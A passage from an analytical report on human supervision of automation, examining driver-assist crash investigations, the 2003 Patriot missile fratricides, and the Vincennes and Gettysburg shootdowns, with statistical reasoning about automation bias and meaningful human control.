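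The NTSB acknowledged that Ford's camera was an improvement on relying on steering-wheel torque alone. But both companies treated a usual sign of attention as attention itself. Tesla drivers could satisfy the sensor with a hand on the wheel, and Ford drivers could satisfy the camera with a brief glance at the road or by looking at a phone in the right position. Two crashes can't show whether BlueCruise drivers supervise better or worse than Autopilot drivers on average.

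The NTSB asked Ford to change the driver monitoring in its new cars so that it adds up short distractions, recognises a phone in front of the driver's eyes and gives earlier alerts. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, because drivers could switch it off, and to stop letting drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit. Ford does not have to follow these recommendations.

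### Crashes without the rescues

All of these investigations began after something had gone wrong, in most cases a crash. If a driver notices that her car isn't slowing for a stopped lorry and brakes in time, she usually drives on and no one investigates.

This makes it impossible to calculate a miss rate from the crashes. If Autopilot drivers missed 1 per cent of the errors that could have led to a frontal collision, there were 21,100 such errors behind NHTSA's 211 collisions, but if they missed half, the same 211 collisions came from only 422 errors.

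It also makes supervisors look less attentive than they are. Suppose that cars make 1,000 silent errors, 950 while the driver is watching properly and 50 while the driver is distracted. If watching drivers miss 2 per cent and distracted drivers miss 80 per cent, watching drivers will have 19 crashes and distracted drivers will have 40. Distracted drivers will account for 68 per cent of the crashes, although drivers were distracted during 5 per cent of the errors and missed fewer than 6 per cent of the errors overall. NHTSA's finding that 82 per cent of drivers braked late or not at all has the same bias, because drivers who brake early tend not to crash.

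The record of crashes is incomplete. Tesla receives data mainly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA notes that only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in 2021 set off an airbag. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB got in touch.

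Some of the evidence, including the phone test in the parked Ford and NHTSA's comparison of steering systems, does not depend on which crashes came to light. Investigations are good at finding the kind of fault this evidence shows, and a manufacturer can fix such faults without knowing how often drivers miss errors.

Investigators occasionally find a driver who avoided the hazard. In San Antonio, a woman in a Chevrolet without cruise control changed lanes just in time to miss the same Honda. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead of the Ford swerved round the stopped cars, but then lost control and hit the barriers. Investigators heard about these two drivers only because somebody else crashed. Their cases show that a person could see the stopped cars and react, but not how many others would have.

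The MIT study of Autopilot had the opposite bias, because it recorded thousands of successful responses but no errors that drivers never noticed. NHTSA's crashes and MIT's successful responses cannot be combined into a miss rate, because they come from different cars driven over different distances, and many of MIT's "tricky situations" would not have ended in a crash. A fair estimate would need records of both crashes and successful responses from the same cars over the same miles, as well as records of unnoticed errors that did no harm.

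## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his jet. Inquiries into these incidents, like investigations of car crashes, are limited because they start from errors that nobody caught in time. They are also much less open than crash investigations, because the full American reports are classified. The public has only official summaries, a few news reports and the work of John Hawley, who studied the shootdowns for the Army and drew on the classified findings.

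### How a battery finds and fires at a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers, a power plant, radio masts and a control station on a lorry. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of three in the control station. One runs the communications, and the other two sit side by side at screens and supervise the weapon. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) explains that the tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, while an assistant helps with identification and fires the missile. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries.

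The computer keeps a running record, called a "track", of the position and movement of each object the radar detects. The software uses the object's flight path and other characteristics to classify the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The crew sees each track as a symbol on the screen, which a soldier can select with a joystick to call up more data, such as the object's speed.

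Friendly aircraft carry a device called IFF, for "identification friend or foe". When the battery sends out a radio signal, the device replies with a code. In Iraq, coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply could mean either an enemy or a friend whose equipment has failed. Missiles never reply, so Patriot's software counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile.

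What the crew has to do next depends on the mode.

| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects and classifies the target | Radar and software | Radar and software |
| What the operator must do for a missile to launch | Authorise the engagement | Nothing |
| What happens if the operator does nothing | No launch | The system fires |
| After launch | The operator can abort the missile | The operator can abort the missile |

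In the terms used for other weapons, the operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Hawley describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, meaning that a crew can stop the computer but has few other ways to influence its decisions. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode, partly because early studies had found that the firing logic handled ambiguous aircraft badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for step-by-step human control, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results.

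According to Bertuccelli, it usually takes about 20 seconds to detect a missile launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load the data. The shorter-range Iraqi missiles flew for only three or four minutes.

In 2003 Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. Its batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A crew therefore had no reason to fire at anything the system classified as an aircraft. Both shootdowns began when the system falsely showed a missile on the screen.

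### The RAF Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The strike killed both crew members instantly. British documents date the shootdown to 22 March because it was not yet midnight in Greenwich. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of an RAF inquiry that had access to American witnesses and the Tornado's data recorder.

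The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched, as their self-defence rules allowed.

The crew had little evidence that the anti-radiation missile symbol was wrong. Programmers had based the criteria for identifying such missiles on the many types available worldwide, which made them very broad. A Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

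The Tornado's IFF had also failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. The equipment had passed a ground check before take-off and the navigator had checked the switches, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF signal during the mission. A Mode 4 answer would have prevented the shootdown. The battery couldn't try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes.

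The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry considered that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The RAF did not list inattention among its eight contributory factors. The closest factor it listed was training and firing doctrine. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited instead of engaging early, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

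US Central Command, which ran the war, also found no negligence. It attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That explanation is accurate but omits the broad criteria and the training, which were American responsibilities. On the same day, Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

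It remains uncertain how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. The RAF gives a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, perhaps because the track was on the screen for a while before the crew had to act on it. A minute might be long enough to radio the next battery and ask what its crew could see, but 10 seconds is hardly enough to read the IFF result.

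It is also unclear which mode the system was in when it shot down the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew had to "decide whether to engage" and that they launched the missile, which sounds like semi-automatic mode. Bertuccelli reported a belief that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode, and Hawley's later account implies the same, but neither gives direct evidence for the Tornado. The computer may have been counting down to a launch and the crew let it continue. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic" but doesn't give the mode for either launch.

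### The F-16 that fired first

The day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Central Command's statement, carried by Fox News on Tuesday 25 March, dated the incident to Monday 24 March, as does the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Bertuccelli gives 25 March, perhaps because the news came out that day.

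The public record doesn't show how Patriot's software had classified the F-16, or whether the battery would have fired. The Los Angeles Times reported that the radar had locked on in preparation for a launch. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising it, but no official source confirms this. The radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, according to an agency report in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), and that alone could explain why nobody was hurt.

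Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on other allied aircrews who had to manoeuvre hard and call the controllers to make a Patriot battery break its lock. Unlike the F-16 pilot, they held their fire. His shot may have saved his life, or it may have been unnecessary.

The F-16 pilot was alert, was flying the aircraft himself and chose to fire, but he still mistook an American radar for an Iraqi one. Friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties in the main phase of the 2003 war, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy. People who make every decision themselves also shoot at their own side, so a friendly-fire death involving an automated weapon isn't enough to show that automation or poor supervision was to blame.

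### The Navy F/A-18

Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could do everything except fire. But as soon as someone returned a launcher to ready, the computer could fire without human approval.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command centre, which wrongly designated it a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also detected what it took to be a missile heading for it and the troops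 it was defending. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The command centre ordered a launch, which killed White.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives a more detailed account. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed Army sources. They told him the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. With seconds left, an officer in the command centre ordered the battery to bring its launchers up. The soldiers could have called up data to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the battery fired before anyone checked.

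Hawley agrees about the order and explains why it was fatal. The tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. Like the Tesla drivers who switched off automatic steering without realising it, he changed what the machine would do next without understanding the change.

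Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives a different version, citing a 2019 report for CNA by Larry Lewis. In that account, the system recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", which would be a clear example of automation bias in semi-automatic mode. Hawley's version seems more likely, because Riggs's sources also described an order that set off an automated launch, and Hawley knew the classified inquiry. But only the full inquiry could settle the question. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators also found violations of standard launch procedures, which the public summary did not describe.

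Sources also disagree about what the symbol on the screen represented. Central Command concluded that the batteries had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. Ten years later he wrote that interference between radar signals had created a track where there was nothing. On this account, the Patriot missile flew to the place where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found White's jet instead. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain they had hit an aircraft.

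An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command eventually decided that nobody deserved punishment.

### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how the shootdowns had happened. Vane described his operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and he was worried about their "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation".

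Hawley's team spent several months reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train. They found that the problem began long before the war. Designers had given operators the leftover tasks that Bainbridge warned about, without testing whether people could do them. Trials had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but developers didn't fully fix the fault and crews didn't learn about it. The system's apparent success in 1991 made these warnings easier to ignore, and a culture of "trusting the system without question" developed.

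Training made the problem worse. Crews rehearsed fixed drills until they were fast, and commanders took that speed as proof that they were ready to fight. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the most important crew positions. According to Hawley, the Army's own board of inquiry judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

Hawley's explanation is stronger because, unusually, he made it before the shootdowns. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about automatic mode, and a technical specialist from the shootdown inquiry later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Having written the paper, he also had a reason to favour this explanation. Nobody outside the Army can check it against the classified evidence, and his accounts are the main public source on what the crews had learned and believed. However, the Defense Science Board held its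 own hearings and reached a similar view of the training and the automatic protocol.

Hawley's best-known figure is that two of the eleven American Patriot engagements in the war, or 18 per cent, were fratricides. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 48 per cent. The percentage also depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired, because the other nine engagements were against real ballistic missiles. If Iraq had fired 90 and the crews had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2 per cent of engagements, although the crews would have been no better at recognising aircraft.

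Like the counts of car crashes, the 18 per cent figure leaves out the errors that people caught, so it isn't a miss rate either. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, but the public record doesn't show how many of them could have led to a launch.

The number of missiles also affects how far a crew should trust the system. The Defense Science Board compared the nine ballistic missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights in the same 30 days. Suppose the software recognised every missile but mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile. It would show nine real missiles and about nine false ones, so only about half of its missile symbols would be correct. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, 99 per cent of the symbols would have been correct. Unquestioning trust would have made sense in the heavy missile attack that Patriot's designers had in mind, but it made little sense over Iraq in 2003,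 when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

### Complacency and its rivals

Hawley diagnosed automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado hardly meet the narrower definition, which requires that other available information contradict the machine. The symbol, the flight path and the lack of an IFF response all indicated a threat, and the crew could not see the wider air picture that might have contradicted them. Vigilance decrement doesn't fit either shootdown, because the soldiers noticed the symbol and responded promptly both times.

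Complacency explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well than one might expect, because the battalion's soldiers had watched their system go wrong for weeks. Before the invasion, Riggs saw a missile symbol appear in the command post and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon, and crews struggled to tell false tracks from real ones. According to Riggs's sources, they fired on 2 April because the track looked unlike any false one they had seen. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it, and it had a launch point and an impact point.

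The crews then mistakenly treated the reports as independent. Two matching reports are strong evidence only if the batteries' errors are unrelated. Similarly, a car and its driver check each other well only if they tend to fail on different hazards. If interference between the radars caused both reports, or if one battery's report influenced the other's, the second report adds almost no evidence. Central Command's account suggests that at least some of the crews' confidence spread this way.

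Isolation probably contributed to the Tornado's loss, but it explains the loss of White's jet less well. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone" and that the links between Patriot and other air defence systems were poor. However, the batteries that tracked White's jet were in touch with the command centre and had each other's reports, and this contact made them more certain of something false. They needed information from a different kind of source, such as an aircraft controller who knew where the Navy's jets were.

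Failed identification equipment is the strongest rival explanation for the Tornado shootdown, because a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented it whatever the crew's state of mind. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" across the force, as it had in many exercises. It is unclear from the public summaries whether IFF also failed on the F/A-18. Loose classification criteria also matter more for the Tornado than for the F/A-18, since tighter ones might have kept the false symbol off the screen.

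Fear of a missile attack probably played a part on 2 April. Intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect missiles with chemical warheads around Karbala. Bertuccelli points out that a missile the crew failed to shoot at could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken shot would kill fewer than ten. Suppose a crew believes a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot two. If the interceptor always works, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 1 in 500, so a crew could have good reason to shoot even if it strongly doubted the system.

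That reasoning is much weaker for the Tornado. An anti-radiation missile would have targeted the battery's radar. When one hit a radar in the F-16 incident, the Army lost the use of the radar but nobody was hurt. A hit could have killed soldiers if they were closer, and it would have left nearby troops without protection from ballistic missiles, but the stakes were far lower than in a chemical attack on an army. Lewis argues for "tactical patience" in such cases, which means accepting more risk to equipment to be surer of the target.

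Patriot soldiers seem to worry more about not understanding the system than about trusting it too much. Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how much damage they could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, and automation bias 3.0. Incomplete understanding also describes the director who didn't realise that "ready" meant "fire". But the rankings were made well over a decade after the war, and people may not notice their own bias. The warrant officers, who were specialists in the system, were more concerned about automation bias than the others were.

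### Whether an attentive crew could have held fire

A perfectly attentive crew would probably still have shot down the Tornado if they had followed their training. Watching the screen more closely would only have shown them the same symbol and the same missing IFF reply. To save the aircraft, they would have needed a reason to wait, such as knowing that the software's criteria were loose or that IFF often failed. The RAF found that a delay would probably have corrected the classification, so a better-informed crew would have had a real chance of saving the aircraft, at least if they had the full minute.

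An operator paying closer attention in the Patriot control station might have prevented the F-16 incident by noticing that the radar was tracking a friendly jet and breaking the lock. There is too little public evidence to say more.

Supervision came closest to working in the F/A-18 case. Riggs's sources described a second battery, about 100 miles further south, whose screen showed White's lead aircraft as a ballistic missile that same night. The crew had orders to launch, but they were further back and had more time, so the officers waited, examined the flight data and didn't fire. The two batteries belonged to the same battalion and had the same kind of equipment, which suggests that time made much of the difference. But this is only one comparison, and the southern crew may have felt less threatened.

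The next day, the crew of the battery that had fired on White saw fifteen ballistic missiles on their screen at once and lost contact with the command centre. They had authority to shoot, but the officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. Sources told Riggs that the tracks were probably friendly aircraft. Hawley's remark that a badly trained crew amounts to "a de facto fully automated system" is too strong if taken literally, because an automatic battery with its launchers ready might have fired at some of the tracks. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote more cautiously that poor training and extensive automation "can result in" such a system.

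Alertness to false alarms carries a risk in air defence that it seldom carries in a car. If one of the fifteen tracks had been a real missile, the crew would probably have let it through. After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled the airspace, imposed a similar restraint on every battery by banning Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so nobody found out what harm the ban would have done.

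## Other air defence cases, and how operators differ from drivers

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved one weapon in one short war, so they may reflect the habits of one army. The US Navy's equivalent, Aegis, combines a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Crews using Aegis shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an American fighter in 2024. Hawley's explanation, that crews trusted the system without question, doesn't fit either case perfectly.

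### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. It was a scheduled flight in an established commercial airway, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) points out. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

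Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said publicly that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 mph, outside the normal air corridor. The Navy's inquiry, Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), contradicted all three claims. The plane was climbing at 400 to 475 mph and had stayed in the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

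Aegis had tracked the climb correctly, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They also say it identified the aircraft as civilian, but this is less certain because the crew can be responsible for identification on an Aegis ship. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, sailors misread the radar data under the pressure of combat and passed faulty information to the captain.

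Hawley's explanation doesn't work here, since a crew that trusted the system's altitude readings would have known the plane wasn't diving. Kahn and her co-authors instead treat the case as an example of bias against automation, but there is little sign that the crew distrusted Aegis. The crew were expecting an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one that weekend, the ship was already in a gun battle, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

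The captain was also looking for the wrong kind of evidence, in effect requiring proof that the airliner was harmless. Crowe said the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

The equipment may still have contributed if its displays made correct data easy for a frightened crew to misread. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the Navy would modify the displays that show information on approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

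The Vincennes case resembles a harmful override, because people introduced an error that was not in the machine's data. But nobody knows what Aegis would have done on its own. In its fully automatic mode, it attacks whatever meets the parameters its crew has set, so with badly chosen parameters it could also have attacked the airliner.

### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts were in the Red Sea, under attack from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of the ships' air defence. In the early hours of 22 December, local time, its crew fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet just after both airmen ejected. Another missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths.

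The Navy investigated and released a heavily redacted version of its report a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the fullest account. The cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, labelled the jets "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. They also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Three systems should have prevented this: the identification equipment (IFF), the Link 16 radio network, over which aircraft report their positions, and a system that pools radar data from several ships and aircraft. All three had known faults when the Gettysburg deployed, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian air power think tank. Link 16 had failed for about three hours that evening. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble (The War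 Zone, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). While the jets were returning, a new shift took over in the cruiser's combat centre without knowing that IFF was faulty (The Washington Times, 2025).

If the new shift had known about the fault, they should have been much less sure that an object that didn't reply to an IFF signal was a missile. Suppose an unknown object flying towards the carrier is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and a missile never answers an IFF signal. If the equipment misses the reply from 1 friendly jet in 100, the lack of a reply leaves about a 1 per cent chance that the object is friendly. If it misses 1 reply in 3, the chance is 25 per cent, though the screen looks the same.

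The Gettysburg case is a clearer example of automation bias than the loss of the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew had almost no evidence that the machine was wrong. On the Gettysburg, "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. Investigators concluded that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025)), but placed most of the blame on the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

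Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, had given a more detailed version months earlier in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, relying on unnamed sources. He wrote that Aegis checks IFF before every launch and blocks the missile if the reply is friendly, but that a software fault sometimes left friendly replies stuck in the computer. In his account, one operator saw a friendly reply from the jet but lost track of it when the ship reduced its radar coverage. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and that message got stuck too. The Navy has since confirmed a fleet-wide software problem involving IFF and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults, but it has not publicly confirmed the rest of Eyer's account.

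If Eyer is right, the automatic safeguard and the people meant to back it up were not independent checks, because the same kind of fault disabled the safeguard and left the people without evidence.

The strike group's commander, an admiral, was another safeguard. Eyer explains that ships under the commander act on their own authority unless he stops them, so he and his staff are on the loop, supervising people as well as machines. After the first report that something was wrong, his battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators thought the admiral should have prevented the second launch. He would have had only about a minute to do so, but a third jet remained in danger for longer.

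The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and sailors who did not speak up forcefully. The training problem was real, since the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, but the summary omits the faulty equipment. After the Tornado shootdown, Central Command had instead blamed the broken IFF and left out the training.

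### Friendly fire in 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, no government appears to have published an inquiry into an air defence fratricide from 2025 or 2026. A Kuwaiti fighter jet shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. The case had first looked the most relevant because CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), published a day earlier, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean a missile battery. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that one pilot may have fired all three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

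On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary assessment that Slayton (2026) quotes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*. If these early reports are right, neither incident involved a crew supervising an automatic missile battery.

### Army practice and Navy practice

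Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita used unclassified manuals and earlier studies to compare how the Army runs Patriot with how the Navy runs Aegis. The two weapons have nearly the same functions. Each can identify targets automatically, and Aegis has counterparts to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. But the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy preferred human decisions and involved several qualified sailors in identifying each target.

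The Navy also taught its crews to doubt their equipment. A 1991 training manual warned that IFF "may be functioning improperly" and advised sending aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, crews were to assume that the contact was an enemy. This made them rely most on IFF when they had the least time to check it. The Gettysburg's crew acted much as the manual advised, although the public accounts don't show that they were following it.

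Kahn and her co-authors conclude that an organisation's rules can encourage or reduce automation bias, but that neither service's approach prevents accidents. The Gettysburg shootdown, a month after they published, supports the second point. Their study doesn't show which approach is safer, because it covers only a few accidents and compares manuals written 11 years apart, and the Navy wrote its manual after the Vincennes disaster. The crews' jobs were different too. In 2003 Patriot crews only had to shoot at missiles, whereas a ship's crew may have to distinguish airliners, fighters, drones and missiles in the same sky.

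### The claim that human control is already nominal

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that in some situations human control of air defence weapons has already become "effectively meaningless". They say the weapons are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and that each newly automated task leaves people with less to decide. They also argue that armed forces have come to accept operators' small role as normal without openly debating it.

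Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems from around the world and examined human involvement in four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. The catalogue is good evidence that automation is widespread, but it doesn't show how crews use these features. The four detailed studies cover only systems involved in disasters, so they can't show how often operators exercise real control. Bode and Watts also support a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and they published their study with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group. This is a reason to check whether the cases fit the argument, though it doesn't make the study wrong.

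Some of the other air defence cases fit the argument poorly. The Vincennes crew, for example, had a large part in identifying the airliner and made the fatal error themselves. The argument fits the Tornado shootdown better, because the Patriot crew had a real decision to make but little basis for deciding differently. The claim about an unspoken norm has some support in American policy, since the Pentagon exempts operator-supervised defences from its most senior review.

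Bode and Watts say that real control requires operators to understand how the system works and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the machine's decisions. By this standard, a person with a working abort button may still have very little control. The Gettysburg's new shift failed the first requirement, because they didn't know that IFF was faulty. The crew that shot down the Tornado probably failed all three.

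### How the operator's job differs from the driver's

The table compares a driver supervising a Level 2 car with a missile operator.

| | Level 2 driver | Air defence operator |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Usually seconds | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Quiet watch | Minutes or hours on a changing road | Whole shifts, perhaps for weeks |
| Training and teamwork | A driving licence; usually works alone | Military training; a crew and commanders |
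| View | The road itself | Symbols on a screen |
| Opponent | None | An enemy who may deceive |
| If the person does nothing | The car carries on | Automatic mode fires; semi-automatic mode doesn't |
| Fallback | Braking, which is usually safe | Holding fire, which may let a missile through |

An operator often has more time than a driver but has to answer a harder question. A driver can brake for an object without knowing what it is, but a missile crew has to identify an object before firing at it. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds, and the crew must launch early enough for their own missile to reach it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. But its proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, whose operators may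 be the least likely to have five seconds.

A battery may wait for weeks between attacks, so its crew should find it harder than drivers do to stay alert. We can't confirm this from the shootdowns, because a crew has to notice a target to fire at it. If a crew failed to notice a missile, the records would list it as the victim of an enemy attack. The Vincennes and the Gettysburg were both in combat when their crews fired, so overload is a more plausible explanation than boredom.

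**Training and teamwork.** Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that armed forces may be unusually well placed to manage automation because they control how their people train and work. By contrast, Tesla sent owners its Autopilot recall update with written notes and no required training. Working in a team also means that several people can correct an operator's mistake. If five people each had an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising an error and objecting effectively, at least one would succeed about 97 per cent of the time.

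But the members of a team are rarely independent of one another, and a commander may never receive the information he needs even when his crew has it. On the Vincennes, a misreading spread from the operators to the captain. In the Gettysburg case, Eyer reports that someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act on it.

When a car fails to detect a lorry, the driver can usually see the lorry. A missile operator mostly sees the computer's interpretation of the radar signals, so a fault in the machine can also corrupt the evidence she needs to catch the fault. When the Gettysburg fired a missile at airmen overhead, the crew who fired it saw only a hostile track. The airmen watched the missile climb from the ship, assumed it was meant for a drone, and then saw it turn towards them.

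Unlike a driver, an air defence crew may face an enemy who deliberately tries to confuse its system by jamming the radar, imitating a friendly aircraft or launching cheap decoys. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that opponents will look for conditions in which a machine fails and then create them. A weapon may therefore have a much higher error rate in war than in tests. A crew also can't safely trust a reply identifying an aircraft as friendly if an enemy could copy it. However, the public accounts of the Patriot, Vincennes and Gettysburg cases, in which friendly and civilian aircraft were mistaken for threats, don't blame enemy deception.

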